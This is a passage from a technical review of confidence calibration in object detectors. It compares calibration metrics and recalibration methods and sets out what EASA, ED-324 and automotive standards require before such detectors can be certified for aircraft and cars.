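Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If boxes scored 0.6 are right 70% of the time by day and 50% at dusk, and both are equally common, the average gap between score and accuracy is zero. D-ECE can also bin detections by the position and size of the box, which would reveal some of these errors. But five bins each for the score, the two centre coordinates, the width and the height make 3,125 cells, and most test sets would leave many of them almost empty. For safety-critical uses, Sicking and colleagues point to measures of the worst estimates, such as the expected tail loss. An 8-pixel error is four standard deviations if the stated standard deviation is 2 pixels, but an average over thousands of good estimates would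 hide it.

D-ECE, like mAP at a single IoU threshold, counts a box that barely passes the threshold as much as a perfect one. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore introduced localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If the 780 correct boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, the score should have been 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.624, and the gap grows to 0.276. LaECE is calculated for each class and then averaged, so that thousands of cars do not outweigh a few cyclists.

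*Beyond Classification* (2023) averaged D-ECE over several IoU thresholds. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. A box with an IoU of 0.6 counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its score is p, the errors at the two thresholds are 1 − p and p, so their average is 0.5 whatever the score is.

The ideal confidence score for a detection depends on whether calibration is measured with D-ECE or LaECE. A pedestrian whose feet are hidden may be clearly present but have a box with an IoU of only 0.6. The score should then be near 1 under D-ECE but near 0.6 under LaECE. A planner deciding whether to brake for a person needs the higher score and can use a variance estimate to judge the quality of the box.

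Variances need a separate check, such as whether 95% intervals contain the true position 95% of the time. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found in *Can We Trust You?* that the variances of a laser-scan detector failed such a check and that recalibration greatly reduced the error.

### Missed objects and flattering thresholds

Neither D-ECE nor LaECE counts missed pedestrians. According to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), this is because they are computed only from true and false positives, which leaves out everything the detector labelled as background.

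The confidence threshold therefore strongly affects the result. If an engineer lowers it in the example above and admits 16,000 background boxes with scores near zero, D-ECE falls from 4.5 to 0.9 because those boxes are almost perfectly calibrated. The useful detections are the same. When Oksuz, Joy and Dokania added one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of zero to real outputs, LaECE improved but mAP did not change. Raising the threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. If only 50 boxes remain, with an average score of 0.98 and 49 of them correct, D-ECE is zero however many pedestrians the detector has missed.

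Most studies used a fixed threshold of 0.3. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, the detector with the worst D-ECE at 0.3 had the best at 0.7. They recommend choosing a threshold for each detector by minimising an error measure that includes missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) explains why thresholds are especially problematic for detection transformers. Training matches each object with one query and teaches the other queries to output "background", but many of them still place an accurate box on the object. A "person" score of 0.03 might therefore mean that the detector is unsure about a poster, or that training has suppressed the score of a duplicate box on a real pedestrian.

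Their analysis also shows how the training loss distorts scores when the match is uncertain. If a query has a probability P of being the match, and background errors carry a weight w, the loss is lowest when the query's probability for an object is

p = P / (P + w(1 − P))

With the typical weight of 0.1, a query with an even chance of being the match does best by outputting 0.91.

Park and colleagues propose object-level calibration error (OCE), which averages over real objects instead of detections. For each object, it takes the mean class probabilities of all retained boxes that overlap it enough and sums the squared differences between those means and the true class labels. Ignoring other classes, a pedestrian with one box scored 0.62 has an error of (1 − 0.62)² = 0.14. If a suppressed duplicate scored 0.02 is also retained, the mean falls to 0.32 and the error rises to 0.46. An object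 with no remaining box has an error of 1.

OCE accounts for missed objects, but it ignores false alarms on empty road because they overlap no real object. It also assigns an error of 0.16 to a correct box scored 0.6, even if boxes with that score are right exactly 60% of the time. Engineers would need to report OCE alongside D-ECE, at the threshold the system will use.

### Three ways to correct the scores

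Recalibration uses a calibration set to fit a simple function that maps old scores to new ones. Two common methods work on the log-odds of a score, z = log(p / (1 − p)).

Temperature scaling divides the logit of each score, z, by a single number T. A score of 0.9 has z = 2.20, so lowering it to the observed 0.78, where z = 1.27, requires T = 1.74. A score of 0.5 has z = 0, so it stays at 0.5 whatever T is, even if only 35% of the boxes with that score are correct.

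Platt scaling replaces the logit z with az + b. With a = 0.86 and b = −0.62, it maps a confidence of 0.9 to 0.78 and 0.5 to 0.35. The confidence for the pedestrian behind the van drops from 0.62 to 0.45.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to equal numbers of boxes, and those boxes are right 50%, 46% and 70% of the time. Accuracy drops between the first two groups, so the method merges them and outputs their average, 0.48, for both, and 0.70 for the third. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data to avoid fitting noise.

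All three methods keep the order of the scores apart from ties, so mAP barely changes. They cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed, and they give every box scored 0.62 the same new score, whether by day or at dusk. Engineers also have to reset the confidence threshold. If they kept it at 0.5 after Platt scaling, the system would discard the pedestrian whose new score is 0.45.

### Simple recalibration against special training

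Other researchers improve calibration during training by adding a term to the loss. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its loss beat strong calibration baselines on six datasets, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Cal-DETR* (2023) claimed further gains for detection transformers.

Kuzucu and colleagues retested these methods. They split COCO's validation images in half, fitted recalibration on one half and tested on the other, using the transformer Deformable DETR. In the table, lower is better except for mAP, and D-ECE and LaECE use the usual threshold of 0.3:

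| Method | D-ECE | LaECE | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| Training loss from *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 9.8 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

Fitting a curve to the detector's output scores gave a D-ECE more than 7 points lower than retraining the network did. The same correction made LaECE worse than leaving the scores uncorrected, so engineers have to decide what the score should mean.

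Recalibration performed poorly in earlier studies because they fitted it on one dataset and tested it on another. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on images from Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs, D-ECE on COCO was 14.2, worse than with no correction. Some of the apparent benefit of training designed to improve calibration also came from comparing it with undertrained baselines. On Cityscapes, the published D-ECE was 13.8 for the ordinary detector and 8.4 for Cal-DETR. After longer training on larger images, the ordinary detector scored 2.9 and Cal-DETR 4.0.

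Isotonic regression also worked across 14 detectors of very different designs. It reduced their calibration errors from a range of 10.6 to 34.4 to a range of 6.7 to 8.9, measured with a variant of LaECE that gives partial credit to badly placed boxes. The main comparison treats recalibration and special training as alternatives, but an engineer could recalibrate a specially trained detector.

Later papers have accepted the result. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) cites it in a study of infrared person detection, and *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) concludes that special training is worthwhile only if it targets something that rescaling cannot recover. Its example is the definition of a correct box. For tiny people filmed from drones, a small displacement greatly lowers the IoU. Two 8 × 8 pixel boxes offset by 2 pixels in each direction have an IoU of 0.39, while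 the same offset leaves a 40 × 100 box with 0.87. Training that treats the tiny box as an error teaches the network the wrong confidence from the start.

### Calibration in fog, on corrupted images and in new places

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers' calibration tended to get worse as images moved further from the training data, and that a temperature fitted on clean images did not prevent this. Deep ensembles generally stayed better calibrated than the other methods they tested. A fixed temperature fails because the correction needed changes with conditions. If fog has already lowered the scores, a temperature learned in clear weather lowers them too far, and if fog makes more high-scoring boxes wrong, the same temperature does not lower them enough.

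Recent networks have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pre-trained networks that classify satellite images. Under synthetic cloud, both recalibration methods it tried left large calibration errors. By the fourth of five severity levels, temperature scaling made ECE worse on average than no correction. In the harshest test, which used severe sensor noise, the models' ranking by accuracy had almost no relation to their ranking by ECE.

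For detectors the evidence is more mixed. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on clean images and then changed the test images. The table gives their variant of LaECE for Deformable DETR:

| Test images | No correction | Cal-DETR | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Photographs from Objects365 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
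| Cityscapes, clean | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes, synthetic fog | 18.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Recalibration still helped under synthetic corruption and fog. On Objects365, where the photographs came from a different source, it gave slightly worse results than no recalibration. The Objects365 result is more relevant to a car entering a new city, where the images are also not artificially altered.

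The fog row shows that calibration can stay nearly stable while detection gets much worse. After recalibration, the calibration error rose by only one point in fog, while the detector's overall error, which includes missed objects, rose from 56.8 to 69.5. The benchmark by Oksuz and colleagues shows the same pattern. Under corruption, Deformable DETR's LaECE rose from 16.4 to 17.9 and its overall error from 72.3 to 81.9, although the detector could reject the most heavily corrupted images. A pedestrian the detector misses in fog raises the overall error but does not affect LaECE, so stable calibration does not show that the planner still receives the objects it needs.

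In Oksuz and colleagues' benchmark, self-aware object detection, a detector must accept or reject each image and return accurate, calibrated boxes for those it accepts. The tests use 45,000 ordinary images, three corrupted versions of each, and 110,000 images without any known object. The final score is a harmonic mean, so one weak component lowers it sharply. The best detector of everyday objects scored 43.5%, and the best on driving scenes 44.7%. They urge extra care before deploying such models in safety-critical systems. The 43.5% detector's low score comes mainly from poor detection, however. It scored 88.9% for accepting and rejecting images, but only 41.7% for the quality of its boxes on ordinary images and 29.6% on corrupted ones.

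Recalibration can adapt to new conditions without new labels by measuring how unusual each object is compared with familiar data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does this for detectors that output three-dimensional boxes, by estimating how densely familiar data surround each object in the network's internal feature space. Under distribution shift, the original detector and a deep ensemble were both overconfident in their class scores. Recalibration reduced this overconfidence, and adding the density information further improved class calibration in almost all cases.

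*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new domains, still describes recalibration without labels from the new domain as difficult. It says confidence scores may become too high or too low, depending on the class, the size of the object and the part of the image. This also undermines the common practice of adapting a detector by retraining it on its most confident outputs in the new domain, because retraining reinforces the detector's mistakes if those outputs are wrong.

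### Detectors that accept any query

An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects described in a text query, so an engineer can search for a new kind of object without retraining the detector. Its confidence score measures how well an image region matches the text. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, found that this score depends heavily on factors unrelated to whether the box is correct.

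One study tested three detectors on eight categories from COCO. Grounding DINO gave small objects an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52. Changing the query from the category name, such as "a dog", to "an object" cut the average score for the same large objects from 0.40 to 0.19. To find half of the objects, the threshold had to be 0.13 for small ones and 0.48 for large ones. A threshold of 0.3 would discard many distant pedestrians whom the detector had located correctly.

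These detectors were underconfident, with an average gap of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. ECE was about the same for both, at 0.102 and 0.110, probably because it gives more weight to the crowded low-score bins, where there is less room for a gap. A correction that raises small-object scores, for example from 0.10 to 0.17, cut their ECE to 0.047. It also brought more small objects into the ten highest-ranked detections (41.5%, up from 34.7%). But average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because more false alarms also moved up. That last test used only 79 image-category pairs, although the effect of object size also appeared on a dataset with 1,203 categories.

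Open-vocabulary detectors can be recalibrated as well as others when labelled images of the right classes are available. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, isotonic regression cut Grounding DINO's calibration error from 13.8 to 7.7. But an operator who types a new query has no such images, and the ability to search for new classes is most useful for those nobody has labelled. *ProCal* (2026) reports that one type of open-vocabulary detector often ranks objects of unseen classes below pieces of background. Choosing the confidence threshold also requires labelled data. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) had to tune the threshold for each model, and the resulting values of 0.15 to 0.2 let through many doubtful boxes.

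### Objects the detector has never seen

A detector with fixed classes can fail on an unknown object by ignoring it or by giving it a familiar label. Oksuz and colleagues treated a low average of an image's three highest scores as a sign of unfamiliar content. A randomly chosen image without known objects had a lower average than a randomly chosen familiar one in about 94% of cases. The figure was over 99% for photographs of house numbers, but 84% to 86% for everyday scenes from Objects365, which look much more like the training images.

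The variances of two probabilistic detectors reached 85% to 88% overall, below the ordinary scores. This is not surprising, because variance heads learn mostly aleatoric uncertainty, but it means they cannot be the only way to detect unfamiliar scenes.

An image-level alarm of this kind has a serious weakness in traffic. If an unknown animal stands in the road among three clearly visible cars, the three highest scores come from the cars and the system accepts the image. The test did not cover such cases, because none of its unfamiliar images contained known objects.

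Other researchers try to flag individual boxes, and most have used the same benchmark. They test a detector trained on PASCAL VOC or BDD with pictures from COCO and Open Images that supposedly contain none of the detector's classes, and count every detection as wrong. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the pictures for *FindMeIfYouCan* and found known classes in them, including people and dining tables. A detector that correctly labelled a person therefore scored worse if its uncertainty method rated that label as reliable.

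They also found that many pictures produced no detection at all, up to 59% in one combination, and the benchmark leaves these pictures out. Suppose a detector draws boxes on 40 of 100 unknown objects and the uncertainty method flags 38 of those boxes. The benchmark result would look excellent even though the detector missed the other 60 objects. The standard scores also don't check whether a flagged box is on an unknown object, so a method can get credit for flagging a false "car" in the background when the detector has missed a camel in the foreground.

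Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, sorted the rest by how closely they resembled the training data, and added measures of how many unknown objects a method finds, ignores or mislabels. Unknown objects that resembled known classes were easier to locate than very different ones, but more likely to be given a known label. A method can therefore score well on very unfamiliar images while ignoring many of the objects in them, and a planner needs protection from both ignored and mislabelled objects.

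Benchmarks for classifiers have had similar problems. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that a recent review of 50,000 supposedly familiar images found 2,597 that belong to none of the 1,000 known classes. Correctly flagging one of these images as unfamiliar lowers a method's score.

### Attacks, robust training and confidence

An attacker can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a slightly altered photograph of a Samoyed that a classifier mislabelled with 76% confidence. A different alteration of the same size left the label correct but reduced the confidence to 2.3%. In a detector, a drop like that would push the box below the confidence threshold. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) treats attacks on confidence as a separate class.

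Image classifiers also tend to be poorly calibrated on unaltered images that are easy to attack. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Qin, Wang and colleagues sorted inputs by how easily a small change altered the predicted label. On all three datasets, the classifiers were generally most overconfident on the most easily attacked inputs.

Robust training seems to reduce overconfidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared many adversarially trained classifiers with normally trained versions of the same models and found the adversarially trained ones less overconfident. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a variant of adversarial training that searches around atypical images for the most confident prediction and trains the network to lower that confidence. The 2025 study of inverse attacks argues that adversarial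 training mostly corrects overconfidence and neglects underconfidence. A classifier always outputs a label, but a detector that becomes too cautious outputs nothing, so training that improves classifiers could make a detector miss more pedestrians.

All of these results concern classifiers. For detectors, a limit on the network's sensitivity would restrict how far an attack could shift a score. If the log-odds of a score could change by no more than the size of the attack, an attack of size 1 could move the pedestrian's score from 0.62 to no lower than 0.38 and no higher than 0.82. The box would pass a threshold of 0.3 but might not pass one of 0.5. This would not make the original score accurate, however.

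### A test that would settle the dispute

Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores to make them accurate with almost no extra effort, and without a special training loss, if they have labelled images from the conditions in which it will be used. They cannot assume that the correction will hold in new conditions, though it is often better than none. It is unclear whether the planner gets a warning about the particular objects that the detector misses or misplaces as conditions deteriorate. Calibration error can't be used to settle this because it leaves out missed objects.

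An experiment could test whether uncertainty estimates stay accurate when conditions change. Researchers would fit every method and warning threshold on clear daytime images from one city, then freeze them. The detectors would include a plain one, a recalibrated one, one with a variance head, an ensemble and a robustly trained version. Test drives would cover dusk, rain, fog and a second city. People would label every pedestrian with the help of a laser scanner, so that the count includes those the camera's detector missed.

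For each condition, the researchers would record how often the detector made a dangerous error and how many of those errors came with a warning, such as a large variance, a low-confidence candidate box or an image-level alarm. If dangerous errors affected 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% in fog, and warnings covered 80% of those errors in both conditions, errors without a warning would rise from 0.4% to 2% of pedestrians. If coverage fell to 40% in fog, they would rise to 6%. Supporters of uncertainty estimates would have a strong case if coverage held steady without many false warnings. If coverage fell in every new condition, the critics would be right that the estimates fail together with the detector.

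The test would need about 35,000 independent detections to cover ten score bins in five conditions, because measuring the precision of one bin to within 3 percentage points takes about 700. Successive video frames of one pedestrian would together count as little more than one independent detection.

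## What certification authorities accept and what detectors still lack

A developer whose detector did well in this test would still need approval to install it in an aircraft. Aviation authorities look at how the developer specified, trained and installed the network as well as its test results, so a good variance estimate or robustness proof can be only part of the case for approval.

### What EASA asks for

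Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, as the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all of aviation. Its requirements do not depend on a particular technology, so they do not prescribe a variance head, a conformal margin or a heat map. EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, using four themes:

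- AI assurance is evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. It includes defined requirements, control of the training data, robustness testing and performance monitoring.
- Transparency and explainability means giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs.
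- Human oversight means a workable role for people, including training, alerts and a way to override the system. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.
- Ethics and societal acceptance covers fairness and public confidence.

Unlike robustness and explainability, uncertainty estimates are not mentioned here by name, but they can still support an application for certification. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers have to identify when a model's confidence drops and show that this does not create an unacceptable risk. A developer could use a variance estimate for that, or simply measure the error rate separately in fog, at dusk and at long range.

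The explainability theme also covers more than the research on heat maps. EASA wants a level of explanation that fits the situation, and a plain statement of when the detector works badly might meet part of that need. Issue 02 of EASA's AI Concept Paper (March 2024), which gives more detailed guidance, separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for the people operating the system. Under that division, heat maps could count as development evidence, and the case for them is strongest in that role.

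The amount of evidence EASA asks for depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA also distinguishes between AI systems that assist a person (Level 1), those that act under human oversight (Level 2), and those that may operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). A detector that points out traffic to a pilot would be Level 1, while one that steered an aircraft away from traffic without supervision would be Level 3.

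### The legal status of EASA's documents

EASA's AI specifications are not yet in force. According to EASA, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. An NPA is a draft that EASA opens for comment before it changes its rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI. Data-driven AI includes supervised learning (training on labelled examples), which is how developers train detectors.

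Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal would connect the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. This is a large job because the rules EASA intends to amend include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground equipment and drone airspace, along with the related certification specifications.

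Until then, applicants can work from the Concept Paper. EASA calls the objectives in Issue 02 usable but says they are not definitive or detailed guidance. It may apply them to a project through a certification review item, a document that records how EASA and an applicant will handle a specific question. Following the guidance does not guarantee approval, so the evidence needed for a detector still depends partly on the project.

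EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). The Level 3 material matters most for an ordinary detector because it covers operations in which the human user may be absent.

Regulators in the United States face similar questions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on work done between September 2021 and September 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

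### An industry standard that stops at level C

Regulators usually leave some technical details to standards bodies. Developers of conventional airborne software follow DO-178C, and a counterpart for machine learning is being prepared by EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

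SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment from 1 August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The groups missed the June target. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) listed ED-324 among standards still under development, and its working group page, *WG-114*, gives the status as draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The target for the accompanying use cases, which will illustrate how to apply the standard, is June 2027.

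The August 2025 draft covers only networks that are trained on labelled data before installation and do not learn in operation. It goes no higher than design assurance level C, which is for failures with major effects. A developer cannot use the first issue if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B.

This limit excludes some of the most valuable uses of detectors. Cima and colleagues rated an unreported loss of detection with traffic present as catastrophic for an autonomous aircraft and hazardous for a pilot aid. These ratings normally require levels A and B respectively. A developer who wants level C would have to show that the consequences are less severe in their installation, for example because the aircraft has another traffic warning system.

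According to the slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Every detector misses something, but the slides treat safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with accepted errors, so a detector that misses 0.8% of aircraft can be "correct" if the requirement allows 1%. Approval then depends heavily on who sets the 1% limit, on what grounds, and on which images the developer uses to measure the miss rate.

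### Cars and the EU AI Act

Carmakers have had standards for this problem for longer. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without anything having broken, which ISO 26262 does not cover. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a half-hidden person, and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including their training data, safety argument and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. In the dusk scene, an engineer might use ISO 26262 for a failed camera chip, ISO 21448 for the van that hides the pedestrian's legs, and ISO/PAS 8800 for the shortage of dusk images in the training set. None of the three documents specifies a miss rate acceptable for every car.

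The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to aircraft and cars indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to these requirements. Articles 107 and 109 make similar changes to the laws under which authorities approve motor vehicles. Developers therefore meet the Act's technical requirements through aircraft or vehicle approval, and the requirements affect detectors in practice only once aviation or vehicle rules include them.

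### The steps of learning assurance

EASA and Daedalean developed the W-shaped process in their first joint project, which ended in 2020. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds a second V because the developer has to verify the network twice, once after training and once after moving it to the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues describe these steps:

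1. Define the requirements for the system and the learned component.
2. Collect, label and prepare the data.
3. Choose the metrics, candidate networks, selection strategy and training environment.
4. Train and compare networks until one performs best.
5. Evaluate that network on test data, including how well it generalises and where it fails.
6. Convert it to run on the operational hardware.
7. Verify the converted network and integrate it.
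8. Check independently that the developer used the data correctly and that they match the requirements.
9. Verify the complete system against its requirements.

The methods are less clear than the order. EASA managed a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find concrete ways of complying. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the partners as Airbus Protect, the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and the company Numalis. They worked on three problems that affect every detector: whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises, and whether it is robust. Their final report is research rather than a list of methods that EASA has agreed to accept. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still found no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's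 objectives.

### Turning "detect pedestrians" into a requirement

No test can show that a system meets the requirement "detect pedestrians". A testable version might require the detector to find at least 99% of people who are 10 to 60 metres away and at least half visible, in daylight or at dusk, within 0.3 seconds of their coming into view. It might also limit the error in estimated distance to 10%.

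That last limit has to be converted into a limit on the error in the box's bottom edge. With the camera from the earlier distance example, the feet of a person *d* metres away appear 1,500/*d* pixels below the horizon. At 15 metres that is 100 pixels, and the bottom edge can be about 9 pixels too high before the estimated distance is more than 10% too large. At 60 metres it is 25 pixels, and the edge can be only about 2.3 pixels too high.

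Benchmarks do not measure whether a detector meets a safety requirement. A box that stops at a person's waist can still count as correct, but estimating distance from its lower edge would make someone 60 metres away seem more than twice as far. A research detector typically comes with an mAP score, which specifies neither a distance range nor a permitted miss rate. An engineer who wants to use the detector has to write the requirement afterwards and may find that the detector does not meet it.

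Annotators also need a clear definition of what to label. For example, if the requirement covers people who are at least half visible, annotators need a consistent rule for judging visibility. Otherwise the measured miss rate depends on who labelled the test set.

### Showing that the data cover the operating conditions

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* treats the operational design domain of the learned component as crucial to the developer's argument, because that domain guides the selection, collection and preparation of data. Listing the domain's conditions is fairly easy, but covering their combinations is much harder.

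Suppose the domain has four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four road types, five distance bands, four degrees of occlusion and ten combinations of clothing and posture. This gives 16,000 sets of conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% requires the detector to detect about 300 independently sampled pedestrians without a miss, so showing it for every set of conditions would require about 4.8 million pedestrians.

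Engineers can reduce the number of pedestrians needed by requiring only that every pair of conditions occurs together, such as fog with each kind of clothing. Fifty well-chosen combinations cover all the pairs, so 15,000 pedestrians would be enough. But engineers could then miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as dusk, rain and a dark coat. Neither plan covers a factor that nobody listed, such as a mattress.

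EASA asks for data that are both complete, covering every relevant condition, and representative, with conditions in the same proportions as in operation. These aims conflict. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, a representative set of 15,000 pedestrians has 150 in fog. Even if the detector missed none of them, engineers could conclude only that its miss rate in fog is below about 2%. They therefore need extra fog images to test the detector in fog, but have to give those images less weight when they calculate conformal margins and the average for normal driving.

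### Choosing a network and bounding its errors

Developers have to fix their metrics and selection strategy before training, whereas researchers often try many versions of a model on a public benchmark and publish the best. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the generalisation guarantees unless the developer controls the process carefully.

For example, suppose 20 networks all have a true miss rate of 1% and make independent errors on a test set of 10,000 pedestrians. By chance, the lowest measured miss rate would typically be about 0.81%. A developer who reported this figure would understate the true miss rate by almost a fifth. This bias is smaller when networks are trained on the same data, because they tend to miss the same people. Testing the chosen network on a separate test set avoids it entirely.

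According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA saw its main challenge in guaranteeing that a network trained on sample data performs well enough on unseen operational data. One kind of bound uses a test set that played no part in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of independent pedestrians in the test set. For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.39 percentage points. A detector that missed 1% in the test therefore misses at most 1.39% under the same conditions.

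Another kind of bound starts from the training data. Because training selects the network that fits those data well, the bound has to allow for every network that training could have selected. If there are H of them,

true miss rate ≤ training miss rate + √( (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A detector with 43.2 million weights of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power of 1.38 billion different forms. With a million independent training examples, the added term is about 22, so the bound limits the miss rate to at most 2,200%, which is uninformative because no miss rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 4.8 trillion examples. Sharper bounds exist, but Andéol and colleagues noted that theoretical bounds for neural networks are often too loose for industry.

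The usable guarantee therefore comes from testing and is no more reliable than the test data. It also applies to an average over pedestrians rather than a failure rate per hour.

### Keeping scores and margins on flight hardware

A research detector usually runs on a graphics card with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. To fit it onto a smaller computer, engineers may remove some of its weights or store numbers in only 8 bits (quantisation). Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold on the operational hardware.

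Eight bits can represent 256 values. If a detector stored the vertical position of an edge in eight bits for an image 640 pixels tall, neighbouring values would be 2.5 pixels apart and rounding could shift the edge by up to 1.25 pixels. For the pedestrian at 60 metres, that could change the estimated distance to 63.2 metres. Engineers can avoid this error by keeping the final layers at higher precision, but rounding in earlier layers can still change the features the network uses to compute its boxes.

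Some guarantees are easy to repair. If engineers can prove that conversion never moves an edge by more than 1.25 pixels, they can increase a 14-pixel conformal margin to 15.25 pixels and keep its coverage. Confidence scores are more difficult because a small change can move a score across the detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector discards a pedestrian's box if its score falls from 0.255 to 0.245, and a wider margin cannot restore it.

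The simplest remedy is to run the calibration images through the converted network on the aircraft's computer and fit the scores and margins there. This takes little work compared with training. A formal robustness proof is harder to transfer because it applies to the original weights and often assumes exact arithmetic. The developer may have to prove the property again for the converted network.

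Verification on the hardware also includes running time and memory. Average speed is not enough, because the running time of non-maximum suppression depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold. Comparing every pair takes 66 IoU calculations for a dozen boxes, but about 35 million if all 8,400 candidates pass. Engineers can cap the number of boxes at 300, which limits the comparisons to 44,850, but in a crowded scene the cap might discard a real person's box. They have to account for this when they measure the miss rate.

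The independent check of data and learning is then meant to find mistakes that none of these tests would reveal. Suppose a dataset contains ten nearly identical frames of each pedestrian, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and the rest to testing. Almost every test frame then has a near-copy in the training set, so a detector that has memorised those pedestrians will still get an excellent test result. Splitting the data by recording or by location avoids this, but someone has to confirm that the developer did so.

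### Updates and changing conditions

Approval applies to a particular version of a detector. Retraining changes the detector's weights, so the developer has to refit its scores and margins and repeat the tests that the change affects. The calibration images also lose their independence if engineers inspect the errors on them and then choose new training images to fix those errors. Suppose a company updates its detector four times a year and, for each update, wants 1,000 newly labelled pedestrians for calibration in each of 20 conditions. It needs 80,000 a year, plus more for the test set.

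An unchanged detector can face new conditions as cameras age, cities replace their street lights, and new kinds of vehicle appear. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and data drift after deployment. A monitor can easily compare current images or confidence scores with those from development. This comparison can show that something has changed, but not whether the detector misses more pedestrians.

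Engineers need labelled data to measure how often a detector misses objects. To have a 90% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 1,200 independent labelled pedestrians from the new conditions. A large car fleet could collect them quickly, although people would still have to find the pedestrians that the detector missed. A small aircraft may meet so little traffic that collecting enough examples takes years.

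The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 excludes adaptive machine learning, which may also rule out adaptive conformal prediction. This method widens its margin after a miss, so the system's behaviour changes in operation even though the network stays fixed. A developer who wanted to use it would need to agree with the authority on whether it counts as learning, and would have to limit how far the margin could move.

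### Daedalean's traffic detector

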